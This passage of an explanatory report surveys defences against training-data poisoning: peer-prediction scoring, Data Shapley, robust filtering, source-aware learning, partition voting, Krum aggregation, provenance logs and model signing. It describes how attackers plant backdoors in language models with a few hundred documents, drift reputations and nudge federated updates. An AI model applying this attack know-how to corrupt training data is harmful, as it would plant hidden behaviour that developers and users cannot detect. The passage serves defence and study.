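If seeing the second answer raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. An informative answer should help predict what others will write, including their mistakes. In the experiments, the score became better at exposing deception as the size gap between the participants and the weak model grew, even when the participants were more than 100 times larger. Using scores from a model with only 135 million weights as a training reward also recovered most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion weights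 had lost through malicious fine-tuning.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. The proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the result for large and varied groups. Both versions assume that each participant has one private answer and either reports or distorts it, so neither covers a contractor whose staff can all submit the same chatbot's answer instead of their own.

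### Paying for what the data adds

Data valuation sets a collector's pay by how much its data improves the model. The best-known method, Data Shapley, comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It defines a collector's value by adding the collectors' data to the training set one collector at a time and testing the model after each addition. The value is the average improvement when that collector's data is added, over every possible order of collectors.

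Suppose a model scores 50% with no outside data and 70% with data from either or both of two suppliers, whose records are identical. Whichever supplier's data is added first raises the score by 20 points and the other's adds nothing, so each supplier's average value is 10 points. If one supplier delivers its data twice under two names, there appear to be three identical suppliers worth 6.7 points each, and the supplier using two names is credited with 13.3. A buyer who relies on this method therefore needs to know which names belong to the same supplier.

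Calculating exact Data Shapley values requires a trained model for every combination of suppliers. With 40 suppliers, that is about a trillion models, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of combinations. The values also measure how much a supplier's data improves performance on ordinary test questions. A backdoor barely affects that performance, so a supplier whose data contains one can still receive a high value for the rest of its records.

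### What a good reputation shows

Buyers usually combine such checks into a record of each collector's past work. This record encourages careful work, but it does little to help the buyer detect a collector who falsifies only a few chosen entries. Suppose 98% of the contractor's 20,000 answers are right, and someone alters 20 of them. Accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. An audit of 3,000 answers has a margin of error of about half a point, so the company couldn't detect the drop in overall accuracy.

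A patient attacker can also earn a good reputation before sending false data. Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT*, describe this attack in networks of volunteers whose phones report measurements such as temperature. The colluding attackers start with true readings, then add a small error that grows with each report until they reach the false value they want. This can look like a natural change, such as the air cooling at night. If the system regularly relearns what normal readings look like, it may accept the false ones, but if it never relearns, it will reject honest reports when the weather changes. Banerjee and colleagues also note that reputation rankings are vulnerable to collusion, since participants can vouch for one another.

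Buyers also can't tell from a good reputation who controls the data now, because a reputation belongs to a name and the person behind the name can change. The lapsed web domains described earlier had years of harmless content before a stranger could buy them, and the intruder at Mercor had access to the systems of an established supplier.

The company can partly make up for this by choosing its own records to check. If 400 of the 20,000 answers give doses for drugs that are dangerous in excess, its vet can read all 400 in about two days. This would catch any errors in those doses that the vet can recognise, but not an attack hidden in the other 19,600 answers.

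## Can a model learn well when some of its data is hostile?

Checks on suppliers miss some bad records, so a developer often has to train on data that still contains a few. Statisticians have worked on a simple version of this problem since the 1960s, in which they try to find the average of a list of numbers when an attacker has chosen some of them.

Suppose 100 clinics report the typical weight of an adult Labrador, and honest reports average 30 kg with a standard deviation of 3 kg. One false report of 3,030 kg raises the average to 60 kg, and a bigger lie would raise it further. False reports change the median, or middle value, much less. If five clinics send enormous numbers, the median moves from about the 48th of the 95 honest reports to about the 50th, which makes it roughly 0.2 kg too high, however enormous the numbers are.

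Asking more clinics doesn't remove this error if one in twenty is still lying. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that when an attacker controls a share ε of bell-shaped data, no method can reduce the error below a fixed multiple of ε standard deviations. Someone who sees only the combined reports can't tell whether the honest clinics average 30 kg and the liars reported too much, or the honest clinics average 30.2 kg and the liars reported too little.

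### Many measurements at once

Records in machine learning usually contain many numbers. Suppose each record has d independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. An honest record is typically about √d from the mean, because each measurement adds about 1 to the squared distance. If d is 10,000, that distance is 100. If an attacker places 1% of the records at a distance of 100, all in the same direction, the average moves by 1. None of those records is unusually far from the mean, so a rule that deletes distant records won't catch them.

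Taking the median of each measurement separately doesn't help much. Each median is off by only about 0.01, but across 10,000 measurements these errors combine into a distance of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A more refined version, the Tukey median, avoids this problem, but nobody knows a practical way to compute it exactly in many dimensions.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a practical alternative called filtering. It relies on the fact that the attacker's records can move the average far only if they all push the same way. If a share ε of the records moves the average by δ in some direction, those records must lie about δ/ε away from the true mean along that direction. They therefore add at least

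ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. In the example, this is 1²/0.01 = 100, whereas honest data has a variance of 1. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the average of the records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would have, stop and use the average.
3. Otherwise, take the records that lie farthest from the average along that direction, and delete some at random, with the farthest most likely to go.
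4. Return to step 1.

Step 3 also deletes some honest records, but on average at least half of the records it deletes are the attacker's. For bell-shaped data, the final error is roughly ε√(log(1/ε)), or about 0.02 in the example if we ignore constants, and it doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

Filtering can leave many of the attacker's records in place, but those that push in random directions mostly cancel out and do little harm to the average. The developer must know roughly how much honest data varies, and the number of records needed grows with d/ε². *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) made filtering work with hundreds of dimensions, but modern models have billions of weights.

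The method applies to training because training also takes averages. Each record has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's loss on that record would change with each weight. An ordinary training step averages the gradients of a batch and adjusts the weights accordingly. A developer can replace that average with a robust estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane explain how this extends filtering to a range of learning problems.

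### When most of the data is hostile

The median fails when half the reports are false, and so does any other method that must give a single answer. If half the clinics report weights around 30 kg and the other half around 60 kg, with the same spread, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which half is honest.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) relaxes the goal by letting the learner output a short list of answers, as long as one is good. It defines a problem as list-decodably solvable with m answers and error r if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, with a guarantee that at least one is within r of the truth.

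For averages, they prove the following. Suppose a share α of n records is honest, the honest records have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and n is at least d/α. Then, with very high probability, the algorithm outputs at most a fixed multiple of 1/α candidates, and at least one is within a fixed multiple of

σ √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. If at least 51% of the records are honest, one candidate is enough.

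If only 10% of the records are honest, the formula gives an error of about 5.5σ, leaving out the constant factor. That would be a large error for one clinic's number, but it is small in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical honest record can be 100σ from the mean.

The algorithm gives each record its own set of model weights and fits them all at once, keeping them inside a small region. Hostile records can affect the honest records' weights only by changing the shape of that region. If they change it much, they stand out, and the algorithm removes them or reduces their influence. It then sorts the remaining weights into clusters and outputs one candidate for each cluster.

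A developer needs one model rather than a list, so Charikar and colleagues propose semi-verified learning, which adds a few verified records known to come from the honest distribution. About log(m) verified records are enough to pick a good model from m candidates, so 100 candidates require only about twice as many records as ten. The trusted reference set described earlier could supply these records.

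The theory requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and neural networks don't meet this condition. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is essentially worthless even for a simple linear classifier, because a classifier that gives even odds to every answer would satisfy it. Testing candidate models on verified records also won't distinguish a clean model from one with a backdoor if both answer ordinary questions equally well.

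### Why it helps to know who supplied each record

Charikar and colleagues treat the untrusted data as one pool, but a developer often knows who supplied each record. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that learning can succeed even when a minority of sources are hostile, and that merging the sources' data first removes this guarantee.

Suppose 40 contractors write 500 answers each, and eight of them are hostile. Honest contractors mention a certain rare drug in 1% of their answers, so the 32 honest contractors write 160 correct answers about it in total. If each hostile contractor writes 20 false answers about the drug, there are 160 of those too. When the answers are pooled without names, the evidence is evenly split, and ordering more answers in the same proportions wouldn't change that. If the contractors' names are attached, the developer can see that 32 people disagree with eight.

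The procedure that Konstantinov and colleagues propose compares every pair of sources using the distance measure described earlier. That measure finds the model whose average error differs most between two sets of data, so nobody needs to know in advance which drug to look at. The procedure keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the kept sources together. Because most sources are honest, any source it keeps must be close to at least one honest source and so can't do much harm.

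In the example, a model that knows the right dose is never marked wrong about this drug against an honest contractor's answers, but is marked wrong on 4% of a hostile contractor's. This difference is hard to notice with 500 answers from each contractor, because two honest contractors could differ by about as much through chance. With 50,000 answers each, chance differences would be about a tenth as large, so the hostile contractors would stand out.

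This is why the guarantee depends on the number of records from each source. If k honest sources supply m records each and a share ε of all sources is hostile, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(km) + ε/√m

The term 1/√(km) is the usual error from learning on a limited amount of honest data, and ε/√m is the error added by the attack. More sources reduce 1/√(km) but not ε/√m. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that some error can remain no matter how many sources there are, unless each supplies more records. For the same 200,000 answers, this is a reason to prefer 40 contractors with 5,000 each over 400 with 500 each.

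If a fraction ε of the sources is hostile and the learner merges the data from all of them, an attacker can in some cases keep the error above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with a probability of more than one in twenty, however much data there is. When 20% of the sources are hostile, that error is about 3%.

The guarantee assumes that honest sources all draw their records from the same distribution. A parrot specialist among cat and dog vets would break this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the developer can count the sources correctly, so it fails if one attacker opens enough accounts to become the majority.

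### Votes between separate models

The guarantees from Konstantinov and colleagues concern average error, so they allow a model to be badly wrong about a few particular inputs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee for each input separately. Their method is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers, and it has three steps:

1. Use a hash of each record to assign it to one of k groups. The hash depends only on that record, so adding or deleting one record can't move any other record to a different group.
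2. Train a separate model on each group, with the records in a fixed order and the random choices fixed in advance. The same group then always produces the same model.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes. Settle ties by a fixed ordering of the answers.

An inserted record can enter only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on whether a dose is safe, too high, too low or impossible to judge. "Safe" gets 180 votes, "too high" gets 40, and the other answers share 30. At worst, each inserted record turns a vote for "safe" into a vote for "too high" and narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions that can't change the result is therefore

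⌊(180 − 40 − t)/2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to "too high" and 0 otherwise. This gives 70 records if a tie goes to "safe", because 70 changed votes leave the count at 110 each. If a tie goes to "too high", the answer is 69.

Deleting a record counts the same as inserting one. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may be placed in a different group from the original. The same vote would therefore withstand 35 altered records, or 34 if a tie goes to "too high".

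The guarantee holds whatever the inserted records contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors whose triggers work only if the attacker has poisoned the training data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, only the count of votes on the input.

The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The last column shows the largest number of changes at which the method still guarantees the right answer on at least half of the test images.

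| Data and type of attack | Groups | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, records added or deleted | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or deleted | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or deleted | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| MNIST, records added or deleted | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

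More groups allow a larger winning margin, but only if the separate models are accurate enough that their votes mostly agree. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 model learns from about 200 photographs and is right only 35% of the time. The votes are spread across more of the possible answers, so the method tolerates fewer changes than with 50 groups. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples.

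The method works much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn what the pictures look like from all the unlabeled pictures in the dataset, and use its own group only for the labels. This would suit a clinic that has its own X-rays and pays outsiders to label them.

A later paper, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), tries to get more from the same data by using each record in several models, in a pattern that still limits how many votes one record can affect. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if an unproved conjecture about the limits of any defence is true, this method and the earlier one are both within a constant factor of the best possible when they use the most data-efficient learner. Large improvements would then have to come from models that learn from fewer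 examples.

### Updates from many participants

In federated learning, the developer never sees the records. Each participant computes an update from its own data and sends it to a central server, which usually averages the updates and adjusts the shared model.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one hostile participant can control any average, weighted or not. If ten participants take part, the nine honest updates add up to S, and the attacker wants the average to be U, the attacker sends 10U − S. ("Byzantine" is the engineers' word for a participant that may send anything at all.)

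The server could instead choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one attacker but fails against two. One attacker sends an update far from the rest, which moves the group's centre towards it, and the other sends an update at the new centre.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore ignore distant updates. With n participants, of whom at most f are hostile, their rule, Krum, gives each update Vᵢ the score

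s(i) = Σ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ. The server uses the update with the lowest score. With 20 participants and up to four attackers, each score covers the 14 nearest updates, so an update needs honest neighbours to score well.

If f of the n participants are attackers, the chosen update provably points, on average, in roughly the right direction as long as 2f + 2 < n and honest updates aren't too noisy. With four attackers among 20 participants, the true gradient must be more than about 9.5 times as large as the typical noise in one honest update. Participants can reduce the noise by using more records for each update. The condition is harder to meet late in training, when the gradient becomes small.

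Krum is weak against attackers who stay within the normal variation between honest updates. Suppose honest updates differ from the true gradient by independent noise in each of many coordinates, and that noise has a typical squared length of 1. Two honest updates are then a squared distance of about 2 apart. If four attackers all send the true gradient plus the same shift, half as long as the noise, their updates are identical to one another and a squared distance of only about 1.25 from each honest update.

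An attacker's score is therefore 3 × 0 + 11 × 1.25 = 13.75, and an honest participant's is 4 × 1.25 + 10 × 2 = 25. Krum picks the attackers' update, and can do so in every round. An ordinary average would reduce the shift to a fifth of its size, because only four of the 20 updates contain it.

This doesn't contradict the proof. When the noise condition holds, the shift is at most about 5% of the true gradient, so the model still improves on its main task. But the attackers choose the direction of the shift, and a small shift repeated over thousands of rounds might teach the model a backdoor. The attack does require them to know the true gradient fairly well. Blanchard and colleagues' proof allows for attackers who see everything, but real attackers would have to estimate the gradient from their own data.

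*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) found another weakness by considering attackers who can corrupt different coordinates of different updates. Every update may then be partly corrupted, and the paper proves that any rule that picks one whole update, as Krum does, can fail.

Krum also uses only one update and discards the rest, which wastes most of the honest participants' work. People often prefer MultiKrum, which uses several of the best-scoring updates, because it performs better in practice. MultiKrum had no formal guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that it is robust, with bounds never worse than those for Krum.

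Krum needs an honest majority, but a developer with trusted data of its own doesn't, because it can compare each participant with that data instead of with the other participants. Konstantinov and Lampert weight sources by their distance from a trusted reference set, and they show how to measure that distance without collecting the sources' data. The developer can send out the reference set and have each participant compute its own distance. If the reference set is private, the developer can instead ask participants for a series of gradients and use them to estimate the distance.

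A dishonest participant could lie in either version. It could report a false distance, or answer the developer's questions using clean data and then train on poisoned data. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the distance calculation on secure hardware to ensure participants carry it out correctly.

### How much of this applies to language models

The 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-weight model made up less than 1/500,000 of its training tokens. At such small shares, the guarantees for filtering and for many sources still hold but are not very useful, because they limit average error, which a backdoor barely affects.

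Filtering also needs too much data. For a model with d = 7 billion weights and a poisoned share ε of one in 100,000, d/ε² is 7 × 10¹⁹ records. That is about six million times the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate cited earlier, even if every token counts as a record.

Voting addresses backdoors directly, but each model would have to be very small. With k models, voting can tolerate at most k/2 inserted records, so a guarantee against 250 documents needs at least 500 models. The largest dataset in the 250-document experiments had 260 billion tokens, which leaves 520 million for each model. By the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

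The guarantee also applies only to a choice among fixed answers, and two language models rarely write the same paragraph. The models could vote on each word as they write, but all 500 would have to run for every word, and each guarantee would cover only one word.

Splitting the data into a few groups might still make an attack harder, even without a proof. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned record can corrupt a whole model, but the backdoor in those experiments failed with 100 documents. If a developer split the data among ten models, each would get about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. An attacker would need about 250 in each of six groups to control a majority, or about 1,500 in total. This estimate assumes that the smaller models are no easier to poison. Each model would also have only a tenth of the data to learn from.

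Evidence on how well defences work for current language models is harder to find than proofs for simpler models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort the established defences against poisoning by when the developer uses them. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious records. During training, it can favour reliable records or limit the effect of the rest, and Li and colleagues include Levine and Feizi's method in this group. After training, it can use a small clean dataset to detect a poisoned model, identify inputs with triggers or retrain the model to behave normally. Of the 15 papers they cite for these defences, 14 date from 2023 or earlier. That part of the survey is background on models that handle one kind of data, so these dates don't show how much newer work exists.

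The guarantees suit small purchased datasets better than web crawls. Suppose the veterinary company wants a classifier that labels doses as safe or unsafe, and 40 contractors each supply 500 examples. The company could group the examples by contractor instead of by hash, and train one small model on each group. A hostile contractor could then change only one vote, even by falsifying all 500 examples. If the models voted 32 to 8 for "unsafe", 11 hostile contractors couldn't have changed the answer. This protection would fail if 20 contractors had copied their labels from the same faulty chatbot, because one mistake would then change 20 votes.

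## What do provenance records prove?

Grouping answers by contractor works only if the company knows who wrote each one. A provenance record can hold this, along with the device or account each item came from, the time, and what people did to it afterwards. Anyone can enter false details in a spreadsheet, so the record is useful against an attacker only if the attacker can't rewrite it.

### Building a record

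Suppose the veterinary company wants a record of how its model came from ten million web pages and 20,000 contractor answers. It first hashes every page and answer as it arrives and keeps the hashes in a list. At 32 bytes each, ten million SHA-256 hashes take up only 320 megabytes. If someone later swaps a page, for example by taking over a lapsed web address before the company downloads it again, the new hash won't match. But the hash doesn't show whether a page was already false when the company listed it, and if the author later corrects the page, a check against the list would reject the correction.

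Harmless changes cause mismatches too. When the researchers who studied lapsed domains downloaded the image dataset CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The researchers found almost no sign of tampering in CC3M, so most of the other 1.8 million images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A developer who kept only images with matching hashes would have lost 62% of those still available.

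To stop an intruder from changing the list along with the files, the company signs the list with a secret key kept on a separate machine. The signature doesn't stop someone who has stolen the key, or a contractor who signs answers he copied from a chatbot. Last month's signature is also still valid, so an intruder could restore last month's files and list, perhaps to bring back a batch the company had removed.

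The company can catch this by logging each transformation of the data between collection and training. Each log entry is a hash that includes the entry before it:

eₜ = H(input hash, program hash, output hash, eₜ₋₁)

Nobody can alter or delete an old entry without changing every later one. If the company regularly publishes the latest value, outsiders can tell when it has changed earlier entries. If an employee slips 250 documents into the data after filtering, the training set's hash will differ from the hash logged for the filter's output, and anyone with the original pages can rerun the filter to see which is right. If the employee instead openly changes the filter's rules to let the 250 documents through, the log doesn't stop them unless a colleague works out why the rules changed. Steps that give different results each time, such as having a language model rewrite pages, are also hard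 to recheck.

Finally, the company hashes the finished weights and signs a statement that links them to the training data, the code and the pretrained model it started from. A customer can then detect whether someone has swapped the weights after release. But the customer must still trust the company's claim that this data produced these weights, and proving that claim requires checking the training run itself.

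The link between model and data is most useful after something has gone wrong. In *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021) built a system in which dataset owners sign statements about their data and developers store a signed list of ingredients with each model. A web tool shows a model's users whether anyone has since discredited one of those datasets. If the veterinary company learned that one contractor had invented his answers, it could use such lists to find every model it had trained on them.

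### Microsoft's authenticated pipeline

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that combines these steps. The three Microsoft researchers adapted it from an earlier system for authenticating images, video and audio.

In VAMP, every dataset, program and model has a manifest, a signed file that contains the item's hashes and a description. If an item is derived from others, its manifest points to theirs. For instance, a fine-tuned model's manifest points to those of the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data, so a user can trace the model back to its original sources. Each signer has a certificate from a certificate authority, a body that vouches that a key belongs to a named person or organisation.

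Large datasets are awkward to check because training software reads them in batches, in random order, and developers often experiment before choosing a batch size. VAMP therefore hashes a dataset in pieces and records where each piece begins and how long it is, so the training program can check each batch as it is loaded. But the publisher must compute separate hashes for every batch size that someone might use.

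VAMP also writes each manifest, or its hash, to an append-only ledger, which preserves the order of publication. A signature alone can't prove that order, because a dishonest signer can set a computer's clock back.

Stokes and colleagues contrast VAMP with statistical methods of detecting poisoned data, which sometimes flag clean data and sometimes miss bad data. The contrast is fair for data that someone alters after the publisher signs it, since comparing hashes almost never gives a wrong answer. But hostile comments on web pages and dishonest labels from annotators enter the data before anyone signs it, so VAMP would authenticate them too. The researchers implemented VAMP as a web service but report no experiments with poisoned data.

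### Using origin to find bad data

A developer can also use provenance records to look for data that was poisoned from the start. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, assume that an attacker controls some sources and not others, so bad records cluster by origin. Removing one bad record may not visibly change a model, but removing all the records from a hostile source at once should.

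If the developer has some trusted records, the method works as follows:

1. Group the untrusted records by origin, such as the device or account that supplied them.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted records. If the model does better without the group, delete that group for good.
4. Repeat for each remaining group.

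With 40 contractors, this means training about 40 extra models. Testing 20,000 answers one at a time would take 20,000.

The researchers simulated a network of devices that supplied data to a simple classifier. With ten honest devices and two hostile ones, the attack cut accuracy by about 20% when there was no defence. The method needed at least 120 trusted records to help at all. With 280, it did nearly as well as a model trained only on the honest data.

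They then varied the share of hostile devices. The table gives the percentage accuracy when each device supplied 50 records. The last column is for an older method that tests records individually and ignores their origin.

| Hostile devices | Honest data only | No defence | Filtered by origin | Filtered by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 93.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
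| 30% | 92.6 | 50.2 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| 70% | 91.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 |

Filtering by origin usually performed best, but with 10% of devices hostile it was worse than doing nothing. A likely reason is that the method deletes a group if the model does even slightly better without it. On a small trusted set, one extra correct answer is enough, and that often happens by chance, so the method deletes honest groups too. The developer could require a bigger improvement before deleting anything, but the method would then miss milder attacks. When each device supplied 100 records, the method also stopped helping once half of the devices were hostile.

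Baracaldo and colleagues also propose a version for developers with no trusted records. It randomly splits each source's records into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, it removes that source's records from both halves so that they don't influence the source's own evaluation.

In a small simulation, one hostile source put false labels in both the training and evaluation halves of the data. When the researchers removed its records only from the training half, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the source appeared useful. When they removed its records from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%, which showed that the source was harmful. This is the only test they report of the version without trusted data, which also assumes that sources act independently. If several hostile sources work together, the others' false records stay in the evaluation half while each one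 is tested, so each can still appear useful.

Both versions look for attacks that lower overall accuracy, so neither is likely to catch a backdoor.

### How good real records are

These systems assume complete and accurate records, but public records are often incomplete and inaccurate. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and legal experts, traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning back to their creators. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues compared the licences they found with those listed on three websites where developers look for datasets. A licence is one of the easier facts to record correctly, so errors here suggest how carefully people fill in the rest of the record, although a licence doesn't show whether the data is true.

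| Website | No licence listed | Agreed with the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The last column includes datasets that were listed without a licence but that the auditors found had a restrictive one. Outright errors were common too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors agreed on 176 of them, found that 122 were for non-commercial or academic use only, and could find no licence for the other 164. They suspect that contributors often mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

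Information also gets lost when people repackage datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets. Only 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. This was often because a chatbot had generated part of the text, and the chatbot's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. The auditors had to trace these restrictions by hand through chains of repositories, websites and papers. A developer who reads only the final label could therefore unknowingly train a model on chatbot output, and the model could pick up the hidden traits that such data can carry.

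Records for models are even less complete. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that owners declare training data in machine-readable form for 7.1% of Hugging Face models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 152,246 models, including the ancestors of other models, and could link only 26% of them to any dataset. In both papers, the links between models and data depend on what the models' owners chose to declare.

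Software firms often keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components that they can search when someone finds a flaw in one of them. An AI bill of materials adds datasets, pretrained models and known limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines lists that the researchers generated with a free tool for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had the basic fields needed to identify the model, but information about limitations, safety risks and intended use was often missing. This suggests that automatically generated lists would leave out much of what a cautious buyer wants to know. The study isn't evidence that developers use such lists, because the researchers generated them themselves.

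### Signed photographs

A content credential is a signed record attached to a media file that describes the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard for these credentials. Leica released the first consumer camera to support them in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe's editing software and some image generators now add them. But they are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them.

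*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a checker would have to treat missing credentials as suspicious to deter people from removing them. This works only if almost all honest images have credentials. Suppose fakes never have them. If 1% of honest images have credentials, finding none multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which barely changes them. If 99% of honest images have credentials, finding none multiplies the odds by 1/0.01, or 100.

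Credentials can also mislead when they are present. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) describes how someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid after that. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard doesn't require tools to check for revoked certificates.

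The researchers also changed the location stored in a photo from a Google Pixel phone without invalidating its signature. The phone had left the location outside the protected part of the file, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the phone and the January 2026 version of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions, but that the April 2026 version addressed none of their concerns. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism or legal evidence.

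### Signed models

Model signing has working tools and at least one large user. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of the first stable version of an open-source signing tool in April 2025. Google (2025), which helped develop the tool, says it lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model published in its own catalogue since March 2025.

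NVIDIA signs the weights, configuration files and other files together. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* says that signing the whole release would stop its attack on the files shipped with the weights, if the user checks the signature each time the model runs.

Elsewhere, the evidence of adoption is weaker. *Case Study* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), presents signing as integrated into Kaggle, Google's website for sharing models and data. But it describes a prototype, which automatically signed each upload with the uploader's account identity. Such a signature would expose a stranger posing as Meta, but not an intruder using a real Meta employee's stolen password. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face allowed users to sign their changes but had no stated policy on signing. Neither NVIDIA nor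 OpenSSF reports how many people check signatures after downloading a model, so it is unknown how much signing protects users in practice.

### What governments ask for

The most detailed official advice on data integrity is *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend using hashes to check data in storage and transit, signing any changes, and keeping an append-only log. They also advise dataset publishers to attach a hash to every item they list. They recommend content credentials too, but warn that these don't show whether the content is true.

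The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 10 requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and policing, to have suitable practices for handling data, including its collection and origin. The data must be as free of errors and as complete as possible for its purpose. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures against attacks that manipulate training data, but the law doesn't specify hashes, signatures or any other method. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

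Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the European Commission. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For crawled text, makers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small firms can list fewer. A reader could learn that a pet forum was among the sources, but not which version of its pages the maker used or whether anyone had tampered with them.

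California's AB 2013 also requires only disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to the public in California have had to describe their training data on their websites. They must state, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed any, and whether they used synthetic data. The law doesn't require hashes or an outside check that the description is accurate.

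### When origin is evidence of truth

Suppose the stated origin of a record is genuine with probability p. Records that really come from that origin are right with probability a, and records falsely attributed to it are right with probability b. The chance that the record is right is

pa + (1 − p)b

Proving the origin raises p to 1, which increases the chance that an answer is right by (1 − p)(a − b). For example, the veterinary company might think there is a 90% chance that the named vet wrote an answer. If vets are right 98% of the time and impostors 80%, proof that the vet wrote it raises the chance that it is right from 96.2% to 98%.

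Proof of origin is a reason to believe a record only when the developer already has good grounds to think the origin is reliable. The company can't get the 98% figure for the vets' accuracy from a signature or a log. It has to get it some other way, for example by having its own expert reread a sample of their answers. If it knows nothing about the accuracy of an anonymous forum, proof that a post came from there gives it no reason to believe the post. A propaganda site could validly sign every article it publishes, and a developer that already knew the site's record could use the signatures to keep those articles out of its training data.

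## What can a computation provider do to a model it trains?

Contractors and websites can change the veterinary company's model only through the training data. The computation provider that trains the model handles the data, the settings, the random numbers used in training and the finished weights, and it can change any of them. The provider might cheat to save money or to do harm.

### Stopping early

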